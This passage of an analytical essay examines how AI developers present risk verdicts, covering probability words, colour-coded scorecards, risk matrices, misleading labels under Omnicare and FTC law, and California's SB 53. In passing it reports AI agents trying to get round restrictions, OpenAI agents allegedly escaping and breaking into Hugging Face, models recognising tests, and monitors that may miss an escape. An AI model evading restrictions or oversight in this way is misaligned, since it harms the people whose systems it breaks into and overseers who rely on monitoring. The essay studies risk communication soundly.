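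Outside review of the August report was thinner than for the earlier ones. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of Anthropic's directors, could have requested an external review but hadn't, according to Mowshowitz. The report includes a review by Claude, which is useful for finding weak points but hardly independent. A METR staff member tested Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

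Outsiders can also assess the risks themselves instead of reviewing a company's argument. METR did this for AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This approach doesn't confine METR to the evidence a company chose to present, though METR still depends on the companies for access.

The US congressman Greg Casar also raised the issue of access in a letter to Anthropic. The company had assured him that its normal safeguards would have prevented the behaviour in the three hacking incidents. Casar replied that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate this claim while the company withheld the logs.

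### Probabilities instead of words

Mowshowitz doesn't think there is a strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium" risk, and he leans towards "medium". Without a definition, readers can't tell how much of his disagreement with Anthropic is about the danger and how much is about the word. Experiments have also found that people attach very different numbers to the same probability word. Publishing a probability would be an obvious remedy.

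A probability would need a time period, which "very low" doesn't give. Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026. If it kept to that schedule, a 0.1% chance of catastrophe in each half-year would add up to about 2% over ten years, and a 1% chance would add up to about 18%. Many people would call both half-yearly figures "very low", but they would probably want very different policies for a 2% risk over the decade than for an 18% risk.

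Numbers would also show gradual change. "Very low, but higher than before" can describe any number of successive increases. Three rises of 50% would more than triple the risk, and the label could still be "very low".

They could also show which disagreements matter. Anthropic claims that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is "very unlikely" to exist undetected, and that if it did exist, the company would be "somewhat likely" to limit the harm. Suppose "very unlikely" means between 0.1% and 5%, and "somewhat likely" means that between 30% and 60% of the harm would get through. Multiplying the two gives a range from 0.03% to 3%. Mowshowitz objects that a company that failed to detect the problem probably wouldn't have limited its effects either. If he is right and all the harm gets through, the upper figure rises only to 5%. The first estimate matters far more because it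 varies by a factor of 50.

Those figures are invented, and Anthropic would have trouble replacing them with real ones. To show by testing that something happens less than once in 10,000 trials, a company would need about 30,000 independent, realistic trials without an occurrence. It can't run trials of a catastrophe at all. Anthropic wrote in August that the probabilities for automated research were "difficult to assess" and that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood. Averaging its experts' estimates would hide that lack of consensus. If half of them said 0.01% and the other half said 5%, the average would be about 2.5%, which none of them believed.

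METR recommended adding an answer such as "<1% chance" to the employee survey, or letting people give any percentage, because "<50%" could never support a verdict of "very low". But it doubted that the respondents could estimate such probabilities accurately. Finer answers would allow the survey to support the verdict if the employees' judgement were good, but they wouldn't improve that judgement. A published result of "0.8%" would also look like a measurement, even though it was an average of guesses.

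A single precise probability would therefore usually be too strong a claim, and a wide range is easier to defend. Anthropic could say, for example, that "very low" means a judgement of between 0.01% and 1% over the next six months, and that "low" means up to 5%. These would clearly be opinions, but critics could dispute them, and Anthropic couldn't broaden the terms without readers noticing. If its experts disagreed too much to settle on a range, it could publish the spread of their estimates, which would be more informative than a shared adjective.

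Precise figures make more sense for things a developer has measured, though they still need interpretation. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 tried to get round restrictions or reach services illegitimately in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. That rate allows up to 100 cases per million and covers only what the monitors caught. In August, Anthropic also published how well its monitoring works. According to Mowshowitz, a second stage of filtering cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discards most of the genuine ones. These figures help a reader judge how likely Anthropic would be to notice a catastrophe developing, though they don't give the probability of one.

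## What words, colours and tables do to a reader's confidence

Readers may take some of their confidence in a verdict from how a developer lays it out on the page. Three scores in neat rows look as if they came from one established method, even if the first comes from a controlled trial, the second from a small survey and the third from a test that the model may have recognised. Visual confidence is the certainty that a table, colour or badge suggests beyond what the evidence supports.

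Samadi argues that tables in AI safety reports can create this impression. A table in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, compares Claude Opus 4.6 with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 on chemical and biological weapons. Its rows cover a trial of how much a model helps people acquire a bioweapon, experts' attempts to draw out dangerous help, two kinds of virology test, and part of a benchmark called LAB-Bench. Some rows contain numbers and others verbal summaries. Some compare people with and without a model's help, and others compare the model with human experts. The table makes these results look more alike than they are. Samadi doesn't treat this as a fault in itself, because no single test could settle the question, and notes that Anthropic described each evaluation and admitted significant uncertainty about the real-world risk.

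In Google DeepMind's tests of defences against prompt injection, attacks that adapted to a defence did at least as well as fixed attacks in 16 of 24 combinations of attack and defence. A table of the fixed attacks alone would have looked just as orderly but made some of the defences seem stronger than they were.

Close reading like Samadi's can show what a table leaves out, but not what readers conclude from it. To test that directly, researchers would give randomly chosen groups the same findings in one of three forms, a paragraph, a table or a coloured badge, then ask people how high they thought the risk was and how sure they were. Experiments on climate reports, food labels and flood planning have measured parts of this, but most measured readers' judgements or understanding, which isn't quite the same as measuring their confidence.

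### Probability words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives fixed meanings to seven phrases. "Very likely", for example, means a probability above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand the phrases this way in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*. They recruited 223 volunteers through a University of Illinois newsletter and had them read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few of them slightly altered. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability its authors meant, and gave the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant.

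One group saw only the sentences. A second could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The other two groups saw a range of numbers beside the phrase in every sentence. One of them saw the IPCC's own range, and the other saw a narrower one. The table below combines the first two groups into one category and the last two into another.

| Phrase | IPCC's meaning | Median estimate, no numbers in the sentence | Median estimate, numbers in the sentence | Width of the range readers gave, without and with numbers |
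|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% | 26 and 16 points |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% | 30 and 23 points |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% | 29 and 21 points |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% | 23 and 16 points |

Without numbers, readers took the extreme phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50%. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The median estimate was the same for "very unlikely" as for "unlikely".

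Putting numbers in the sentence reduced the share of readers' estimates outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%. That is worth a few extra characters, but a lot of misunderstanding remained. Half the readers who saw "very unlikely" with a figure below 10% next to it still answered 17% or more. A double negative in one of the three "very unlikely" sentences may have contributed, but it probably wasn't the main cause, because Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase.

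The separate table of definitions helped much less. For the four phrases above, 13.5% of the ranges given by people who could consult it fell entirely within the IPCC's definitions, compared with 6.1% from people who couldn't. OpenAI's system cards use the words "High" and "Critical", but define them in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework. If readers of system cards behave like these volunteers, few will apply the definitions correctly, even when they can easily look them up.

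The volunteers' age, sex and attitudes to climate change didn't explain the differences between them. That makes it less likely that they were simply reading their own opinions into the words, although volunteers from one campus are a narrow sample. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a much larger study from 2014, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Participants read eight IPCC sentences and were randomly assigned to see either the usual table defining the phrases or numbers beside the phrases. In every sample, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Numbers beside the words brought their estimates closer to the definitions and made the phrases' meanings more alike across languages.

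*Lost in translation?* compared how British and Chinese readers interpreted the IPCC's probability phrases. The Chinese readers' interpretations varied more and were much further from the IPCC's definitions. This matters for AI reports too, because companies release their models in many countries.

Some IPCC contributors were unconvinced. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft a summary for policymakers, told Verma, Howgego and Padma of the news site SciDev.Net that officials from 195 countries had understood the terms and that none had raised a serious objection. Officials who work with these reports may well read them better than the general public. But two officials who attach different numbers to "very likely" can both approve the same sentence without noticing their disagreement, so a lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood it the same way.

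Another remedy is to base the definitions on how readers already use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) did this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. According to Budescu's summary, they derived new cut-offs from the American responses to the large survey and tested them on the Australian and British ones. About 40% of estimates agreed with the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Using separate samples was a sound check, but some of the improvement comes from widening the ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely", which captures more answers even if readers understand the sentence no better.

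Defining probability terms to match a typical reader's guess would work badly for catastrophic risks. If Anthropic defined "very low" this way, the term might cover probabilities that almost nobody would accept for a catastrophe. A developer would do better to keep a strict definition and print it beside the term every time.

The climate results can't be used to convert AI verdicts into probabilities. The lowest-probability phrase that Budescu and colleagues tested was "very unlikely", which means under 10%, while arguments about catastrophic AI risk often depend on differences far below 1%. They also cite Patt and Schrag, who showed that people interpret probability words differently depending on how severe the event is. A "low risk" verdict may also combine severity with probability, whereas "unlikely" covers only probability.

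The general lesson applies to AI evaluation reports better than the exact numbers do. When Anthropic changed its verdict on misalignment from "very low" to "low", it relied on readers to notice the missing "very" and interpret the change. Among readers of the IPCC's sentences who saw no numbers in them, 64% put at least some of the phrases in the wrong order, and 50% of those who saw numbers still did.

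Readers tend to pull probability words towards the middle of the scale, which weakens strong reassurances as well as strong warnings. A developer's "very low" may therefore sound more alarming than the developer meant. This error makes readers less sure, so if labels do make readers overconfident, probability words are probably not the main cause.

Readers may also disagree about what event the probability refers to. One IPCC sentence concerned a "large abrupt transition" in an ocean current, and people could differ over what counts as large. They could likewise differ over "meaningful" in "very unlikely to give meaningful help with a weapon", and putting a number beside "very unlikely" wouldn't fix that. Budescu and colleagues recommend defining the event as precisely as possible before giving it a probability.

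### Colour

In 2013 Jonathon Schuldt of Cornell University tested whether the colour of a calorie label changes how healthy people think a food is. According to the consumer publisher Bottom Line Inc, 93 students saw a picture of a chocolate bar with either a green or a red label. Both labels listed 260 calories, or 13% of the daily value. On a scale from 1 to 9, students rated how healthy the bar was compared with most others. The average rating was 4.97 for the green label and 4.37 for the red.

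People rated the green-labelled bar about average for healthiness and the red-labelled bar slightly below, on a scale with a midpoint of 5. Bottom Line Inc reports this as people seeing the green-labelled bar as healthier than other bars. The experiment had no neutral label, so it is also unclear whether the green label raised ratings or the red label lowered them.

Schuldt's second experiment compared green labels with white ones. People who cared little about healthy eating rated the two bars about equally. Those who cared most gave the green-labelled bar 5.39 and the white-labelled one 4.20, a gap about twice as large as in the first experiment. The sample was small, with 39 people recruited online, according to NCCOR, an American research collaborative on childhood obesity. The difference appeared in only one part of that sample, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

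If this finding holds up, the readers who care most about a subject can be the most influenced by colour, perhaps because they look to the label for guidance while others ignore it. The same could be true of a safety-minded customer who reads a scorecard with a green "Low", but buying an AI model is very different from buying a chocolate bar. A shopper spends seconds on a familiar, cheap product and can't easily look anything up, while a company may spend weeks on the decision and have staff who can read the system card.

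The calorie count was on the label in both conditions, yet colour still affected people's judgement. An AI developer therefore can't assume that printing a score in a green cell cancels out the effect of the green.

Broader research on colour gives less consistent results. *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion*, a review of experiments on colour and performance, examines whether seeing red before a test makes people do worse. Of 50 results in the best-known group of studies, 28 showed no effect and seven were mixed. The review found support for an effect under particular conditions but not for a general one. These studies mostly measure performance, so they don't contradict Schuldt. They are still a reason not to predict readers' responses to a scorecard from the supposed meaning of red or green.

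Colour can also help. *Absolute risk representation in cardiovascular disease prevention* describes focus groups in which patients and doctors discussed how to present a person's risk of heart disease. Patients found colour familiar and powerful, and one put a thermometer graphic in their top three because of the red. Colour could also mislead, according to the study. A red cell is a good way to get a busy reader's attention, provided the developer can defend the verdict it represents.

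### Grids and the spacing of levels

A table or grid can also mislead if its categories look evenly spaced but the things they measure are not. In the UK government's National Risk Register, each step up in likelihood on the risk matrix is about a fivefold increase. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments on whether people understand such grids, which is a separate question from the grids' mathematical faults.

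In the first, 1,426 British adults saw made-up flood risks in one of four formats: a standard grid, a grid with square cells, a grid whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner, or a short paragraph. They then answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two measures had reduced the likelihood more. Average scores ranged from 7.2 to 7.75, less than half marks in every format. Only the grid with growing cells did significantly better than the paragraph, by about half a question.

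The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the numbers on the axes. Some participants saw levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Sutherland and colleagues told both groups that each level was five times as great as the one before. Participants with the 1-to-5 labels scored 7.61 out of 18 on average, and those with the 1-to-625 labels scored 10.39. The difference is about 0.7 standard deviations, much larger than any effect of the grid's shape. It shrank somewhat but remained substantial when the researchers excluded questions that people could answer by reading a ratio off the axis.

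So telling people once that the steps were fivefold was much less effective than building this into the labels. OpenAI's levels have a similar problem. OpenAI defines "Critical" as opening up a new kind of route to severe harm, but the label makes it look like just the next step up from "High". A reader who learned the definition from the framework could easily forget it by the time they reached a scorecard.

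Copying the remedy directly would be a mistake, because nobody has established whether Critical is five or 50 times as dangerous as High. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that numbers such as 125 and 625 could make a rough assessment look more precise than it is. A developer could instead put the definition in the table cell, for example "Critical: opens a new route to severe harm". Numerical labels suit quantities that a developer has estimated, such as a range of probabilities.

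In the second experiment, both kinds of grid beat text by a little over one point out of 24 on a broader score that included simpler questions. Each grid showed only one or two risks, and Sutherland and colleagues suspect that this is why the format mattered so little. A table may help more in a system card with dozens of results, but a reader can understand what a cell contains and still trust it too much.

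Experts can misread logarithmic scales too. Sutherland and colleagues cite an earlier survey of professional ecologists in which 93% of respondents correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56% did so for graphs with logarithmic scales, on which each equal step multiplies the value. Readers' preferences are also a poor guide to which labels work best. In the second experiment, 42% preferred the 1-to-5 labels and 35% preferred the 1-to-625 labels, although the 1-to-625 labels led to far better answers.

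### Making numbers and ranges usable

A number beside a word needs a comparison too. In the heart disease focus groups, most patients who saw only the figure 16% thought their risk was safe, because it wasn't 75% or 80%. They became concerned when they learned that 16% was a high risk for this disease. The figure alone reassured one patient, who reacted quite differently to the idea of having twice the average risk for their age. Focus groups can't show how common such reactions are, but the reasoning is easy to follow, and readers of AI reports are likely to reason the same way. They would learn little from Model 2's 62.8% on CoBench without Anthropic's 85% threshold beside it.

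Readers also need some idea of how much a figure could vary, and AI researchers often don't give one. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of bias in AI hiring tools and found that in 75% of cases they reported results without any estimate of variability.

Their review illustrates why this matters with a common rule that a hiring process is unfair if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Suppose an AI tool averages 85% and its results follow a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is 5 points, about 16% of its results will be unfair. If it is 10 points, about 31% will be. For a tool that averages 75%, the same increase in standard deviation reduces the share of unfair results from about 84% to 69%. A table of averages would not show either change.

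A range shows this at a glance, and readers respond to its width. In the IPCC experiment, readers who saw narrow ranges beside the phrases gave narrower ranges in their own answers. For "very likely", theirs spanned 11 points, compared with 23 for readers who saw the IPCC's wider definitions. Ranges are therefore useful, but a narrow one can persuade readers even when the evidence is weak, as with a range of 0.2–0.4% based on a few employees' guesses. Budescu and colleagues recommend that a statement be only as precise as its evidence, and that authors narrow the standard range for a phrase only when they can justify it.

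Wilson and colleagues suggest two other aids. The first is to compare a probability with a familiar event, so that "between 25% and 50%" becomes between the chance of tossing two heads in a row and the chance of tossing one. This helps with middling probabilities but is less useful for very small ones, since 0.1% is about the chance of ten heads in a row. The second is to rate the knowledge behind an estimate as strong, moderate or weak, which would distinguish a 1% risk based on thousands of trials from a 1% risk based on a discussion. They also propose a standard "AI Risk Report Card" for presenting this information, and say that future work should test whether it helps readers.

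### Colours that merge when the evidence is weak

An ordinary colour scale shows the verdict but not the strength of the evidence, so a weakly supported "Low" gets the same green as a well-supported one. In 2018, Correll, Moritz and Heer proposed a colour scale that merges categories as uncertainty grows, so readers can't see distinctions that the evidence doesn't support. Each level has its own colour when the evidence is strong, neighbouring levels share a colour when it is weaker, and every level gets the same grey when it is very weak.

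Here is how it could work for an invented model with four possible levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical.

| Area | Best estimate | Evidence | Ordinary colour | Merged colour and wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | High | Strong: three different tests agree | Orange | Orange, "High" |
| Biology | Low | Moderate: safe stand-in tasks only | Green | Pale blue, "Low or Medium" |
| Persuasion | High | Moderate: one small study | Orange | Dull purple, "High or Critical" |
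| Autonomy | Low | Weak: the model often recognised the tests | Green | Grey, "Level not established" |

With the ordinary colours, a reader sees two green areas and two orange ones. The developer knows very little about autonomy, yet it looks as safe as biology. With the merged colours, the reader can see that only the cybersecurity rating is firm.

The scheme also needs fewer colours. Showing four levels at three strengths of evidence would normally take 12, more than most readers could keep in mind. Merging reduces this to seven: four for strong evidence, two for moderate and one for weak.

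Fixed pairs can mislead, however. Suppose the small persuasion study is compatible with Medium or High but rules out Critical. The scorecard would show "High or Critical", which leaves out a level the study allows and includes one it rules out. The developer could add "Medium or High" as a third pair. This brings the total to eight colours, but in a safety report the extra colour is worth having because it lets the wording match the evidence.

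A developer could get a grey cell by testing badly, and grey looks less worrying than red. Some readers may also think grey means there is nothing to report. The cell therefore needs to say what the developer is doing about the uncertainty, as in "Level not established; treated as High". Readers would then see both the precautionary decision and the weakness of the evidence. Schuldt's results are a good reason to test experimentally whether people read grey as intended before adopting any colour scheme.

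### Whether caveats cost trust

A developer might worry that these ranges and qualifications will make readers trust it less and give its opponents material. Budescu and colleagues note that some critics of the IPCC used uncertainty as an excuse to dismiss its findings altogether. Some critics of an AI company could quote its doubts as an admission of danger, while others could quote them as proof that the warnings are guesswork.

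The IPCC experiment partly answers this worry, because it suggests that readers don't always take an unqualified word as a firm statement. People who saw "very likely" without numbers thought it could mean anything within a range of 26 points, compared with 16 points for people who saw numbers. Adding the numerical range made the statement seem more definite. The answer is only partial because the experiment didn't measure trust, and a badge such as "High" may sound firmer than "very likely".

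The kind of caveat probably matters too. "Five repeat runs gave scores between 15 and 21" shows readers how much doubt is appropriate, while "These results have limitations" only gives them a reason for doubt. Wilson and colleagues report some agreement among risk specialists that probabilities are more informative and trustworthy when they come with a judgement of how strong the underlying knowledge is. The public may react differently, and Wilson and colleagues call for more research on how well people understand risk.

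Even if a caveat reduces trust, it can leave readers better informed, for example by making them less sure of a result from one small study. A company can also lose trust when someone else supplies a caveat it left out, as METR did for Anthropic's employee survey. Adding a clause to the original report would have been less embarrassing than a correction.

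## When a label misleads although the details are disclosed

A developer can include the right caveat and still mislead readers. A well-known example comes from NASA. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers tried to assess the damage while the crew was in orbit. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts.

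The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reproduced one of the engineers' slides in its report later that year. The title was "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which sounds as if the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles were safer than the calculations suggested. Near the bottom, in a lower-level bullet, the engineers had written that the flight condition was significantly outside the test database. The line below gave the sizes: 1,920 cubic inches for the foam and 3 for the test pieces, a ratio of 640. (Later analysis put it at about 400.)

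"Conservatism" referred to the tendency of Crater, a computer model of tile damage, to predict deeper holes than tests produced. Crater had predicted that the foam would go through the tile. The engineers discounted this partly because the model had overpredicted in tests, but those tests used debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam. Edward Tufte, a specialist in presenting data whose analysis the board used, suggested that the title should have made clear that the models were irrelevant, and the slide already contained the information needed to write such a title.

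The board could easily understand how a senior manager might read the slide without realising that lives were at risk. A blunter title would have given the managers a reason to reconsider, though it might not have saved the crew. Managers had already turned down requests for images of the wing, and the slide was about tiles, while the fatal hole was in the carbon panels on the wing's front edge.

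### Four kinds of misleading label

The title was arguably true, so a fact-check would not have corrected it. An invented AI case makes it easier to separate the ways a label can go wrong. A developer gives Model Y 20 exploit-writing tasks with its misuse filters on, and the model solves two. An outside firm gets past the filters in an afternoon, and the model then solves 14. The developer writes "We believe Model Y poses a low cyber risk" on page 1 of a 120-page system card and reports the outside firm's result on page 91.

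Whether this label is false depends on what the developer means by "low". If the developer's published definition is fewer than five tasks solved with the filters off, the label is false, and the developer has to change it because a footnote can't make it true.

If the definition is fewer than five tasks with the filters on, the label is true, but most readers will infer that attackers can't get much out of Model Y. "Logic and Conversation" (1975), by the philosopher Paul Grice, explains inferences like this. People normally assume that a speaker is being truthful, relevant and as informative as the occasion needs, and they use that assumption to work out what the speaker means. In Grice's example, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil applying for a philosophy job and mentions only his excellent English and regular attendance. The teacher must know more than that, and must know that the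 reader wants more, so the reader concludes that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy.

Readers of page 1 reason in the same way. They know a risk verdict is supposed to tell them how much to worry, and they assume the developer would have mentioned a result seven times as high if it had one. So they reasonably but wrongly conclude that it has no such result.

Grice also pointed out that a speaker can cancel an implied meaning. "Some of the guests have left" suggests that others are still there, but the speaker can add "in fact, all of them have". This works because the listener hears the correction straight away. A correction on page 91 won't reach anyone who stopped at page 1, so the developer needs to move it next to the label.

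A label can also be too vague for any test result to contradict. If the developer wrote that it was "managing Model Y's cyber risk responsibly", each reader would have to decide what that meant. Anthropic's undefined "very low" has some of this weakness. METR could find the published evidence inadequate, but nobody could have shown that the label itself was false. A developer can avoid this problem by defining the label so that some possible result would fail to meet the definition.

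A label can also alarm people without grounds. Suppose the developer rated Model Y "Critical" because the word seemed legally safer. Readers would assume the developer had evidence of the danger when it had none, and security teams might refuse a tool that could have helped them. A precautionary label doesn't mislead in this way if the developer names the test that failed to rule out the danger, because readers can then see the grounds for the label.

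### Opinions that leave out their basis

Most risk verdicts are opinions, and an opinion that starts with "we believe" is hard to refute. American courts have decided when an honest opinion can still mislead, and the leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, told investors in the registration statement for a share offering that it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued the company.

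The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about what it investigated or knew, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the opinion. A company may mislead investors if it writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer or against its lawyers' advice. It doesn't have to mention every contrary fact, however. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer had doubts, the company could leave out the doubts.

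The law in this case covers only documents for selling securities, but the reasoning also applies to Model Y. The developer's verdict would fail the test if the card had left out the outside firm's result, because readers expect "we believe the risk is low" to fit what the developer knows. It would probably also fail if the developer had run no cyber tests. Doubts from one tester out of seven would not make it fail.

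The developer would probably pass the Court's test if the result were on page 91, because the Court assumes an investor reads each statement in light of the whole document, including its hedges and any conflicting information. The Court didn't decide whether Omnicare had misled anyone. It sent the case back and told the lower court to weigh a lawyer's alleged warning about one contract against the caveats Omnicare had printed.

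The Court also observed that a precise opinion implies the speaker did more work to form it. An executive who believes the company has "1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" seems to have checked more carefully than one who believes it has enough stock. Similarly, a developer that puts a risk at 1.2% implies that it has a method that can distinguish 1.2% from 2%.

Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with part of the decision but thought the Court read too much into "we believe". He argued that people who rely on an expert also rely on the expert to decide how much investigation is enough. In his view, an expert's opinion implies that the expert holds it sincerely, considers the basis sufficient and isn't certain. He feared that after any mistake, critics would argue that the expert should have investigated more. Under his rule, a developer that honestly thought its filtered tests were enough would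 not have misled anyone by relying on them, however poor other specialists considered those tests.

The majority replied that a company has special knowledge of its business that ordinary investors lack, and that this law makes it liable for misleading omissions even if it didn't mean to deceive. The special-knowledge argument is stronger for AI than for most products, because outsiders rarely get to test a model with its safeguards off. But Scalia's worry also has some merit here, because the Court wants readers to take an industry's customs into account, and AI developers have few settled customs about how much testing is enough.

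### Headlines and fine print

American consumer law assumes a much less patient reader. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably and if it matters to that person's choices. The commission judges the net impression of the whole advertisement. It explained that accurate text may not correct a false headline because reasonable consumers "may glance only at the headline". If reasonable people could take a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false one.

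The FTC (2016) later restated that any information needed to prevent deception must be prominent and unambiguous. In guidance for advertisers, it also wrote that consumers shouldn't have to hunt for a disclosure.

Model Y's card fails by this standard. A reasonable customer who sees "low cyber risk" on page 1 will think attackers can get little help from the model, and few customers will reach page 91. The card would probably pass the test in *Omnicare* and fail the FTC's, because the *Omnicare* test assumes that people read more of the document.

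| What the developer does | Test in *Omnicare* | FTC's net-impression test |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the outside firm's result | Fails | Fails |
| Puts it on page 91 only | Probably passes | Probably fails |
| Puts it beside the label | Passes | Passes |

The reader a developer should assume depends on who will see the label. The FTC judges an advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know, and a developer could reasonably expect more of its readers if only security specialists read the system card. But labels are also repeated in launch posts and news stories, and used in purchasing decisions, without the card. A developer that wants to be honest with all those readers should write the label to pass the FTC's test and the rest of the card to pass the test in *Omnicare*.

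Neither test makes a company responsible for every misunderstanding. The FTC gives the example of someone who believes all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. A reader who took "low cyber risk" to mean that Model Y could never produce malicious code would be making a similar mistake.

Both tests work least well on vague claims. The FTC generally ignores exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, so it might ignore a phrase like "industry-leading safety". But it refused to excuse a company that had called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the company's other claims would have led people to take the phrase seriously.

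### What AI law requires

California's SB 53 includes a rule on misleading statements specifically for AI developers. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* prohibits developers of frontier models (roughly, the largest and most capable ones) from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

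Catastrophic risk in this law means, broadly, a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A misleading label for a smaller danger would fall outside the rule. The law also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. If the danger were large enough to count, Model Y's developer might struggle to use that exemption, since it knew about the outside firm's result when it wrote page 1. But the section doesn't specify whether a caveat must appear next to the claim it qualifies, so a court would have to decide whether the caveat on page 91 was enough.

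A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that the rule gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The Supreme Court dismissed a similar objection in *Omnicare*, reasoning that companies need to talk to sell. That answer is less convincing for AI risk, which few companies need to discuss to win customers. A better answer is that SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved when they release a new frontier model. They can redact some details, such as trade secrets, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why. The commenter's worry still applies to interviews and blog posts, where frank remarks are voluntary.

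The European Union relies more on officials. Developers that sign the safety chapter of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) send the EU's AI Office a full report on each of their most capable models. Where necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks, they also publish a summary that describes the risk assessment's results and the safeguards at a high level. They can leave out details that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Officials can therefore compare the summary with the full report, but the public may not have the details, so the summary has to be accurate on its own.

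California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but for weeks missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped.

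The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct, and that no court had yet ruled on the claims. In *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the state seemed to be singling the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack.

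The honesty questions in this case concern assurances like "constant oversight" rather than ratings such as "Critical". If nobody was watching the agents, the assurance was false. If monitors were running but couldn't catch an escape, it may have been literally true but still misleading. OpenAI's later reports help people understand the attack, but they can't change what the public believed beforehand. The FTC similarly holds that a company may break the law by attracting a buyer through deception, even if the buyer learns the truth before paying.

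### Choosing the threshold after seeing the result

A developer can disclose every detail and still give a misleading label if it chooses its threshold and counting method after seeing the results. Suppose a model attempts 40 tasks. It solves 17 at the first attempt (42.5%) and 23 in at least one of five attempts (57.5%). A threshold of either 40% or 50% would be defensible, as would either way of counting. Three of the four combinations put the model above the threshold. A developer that has seen the results can pick the fourth, which counts only first attempts and sets the threshold at 50%, and truthfully report that the model fell below the threshold.

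The developer also chooses the wording, and could describe 17 out of 40 as "below the threshold", "approaching the threshold" or "not enough to rule the capability out". It often has a release date to meet and customers waiting, so it has an incentive to prefer the first. It can do so without being dishonest, because people tend to look harder for mistakes in results they dislike, and after a few such checks the reassuring reading can seem like the most careful one. Occasionally the developer has an incentive to choose the more alarming wording, since "Critical cybersecurity capability" is also an advertisement for a powerful product.

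The remedy is for the developer to settle and record its choices before testing: the tasks, the number of attempts, whether the filters are on, the threshold, and the sentence it will publish for each possible outcome. Outsiders also need a way to check the record. OpenAI pre-registered its persuasion thresholds for GPT-4o but never published the values. A developer that can't reveal a threshold for security reasons could deposit it with an outside body before the tests begin.

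Some evidence from medicine suggests that this matters. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute before and after 2000, when researchers began registering their main outcome measures in advance. Of the 30 earlier trials, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 later ones (8%). The drop is large enough to take seriously, though other changes in the trials may explain part of it.

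SB 53 requires only a small part of this. Large developers must publish how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. If they materially change their framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could still change a threshold after seeing a worrying result, as long as it published a justification, and it could leave the cut-off for an individual test out of the framework.

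Even when a threshold is fixed in advance, a developer that has already tested an early version of the model can guess the final score and choose a threshold the model is likely to pass easily. Setting the threshold before training starts, or letting outsiders set it, would help. Tests also go wrong in unexpected ways, such as when a model turns out to have seen the answers. The developer should then be free to depart from its plan, as long as it publishes the verdict under the original plan alongside the new one.

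### Summaries too hedged to use

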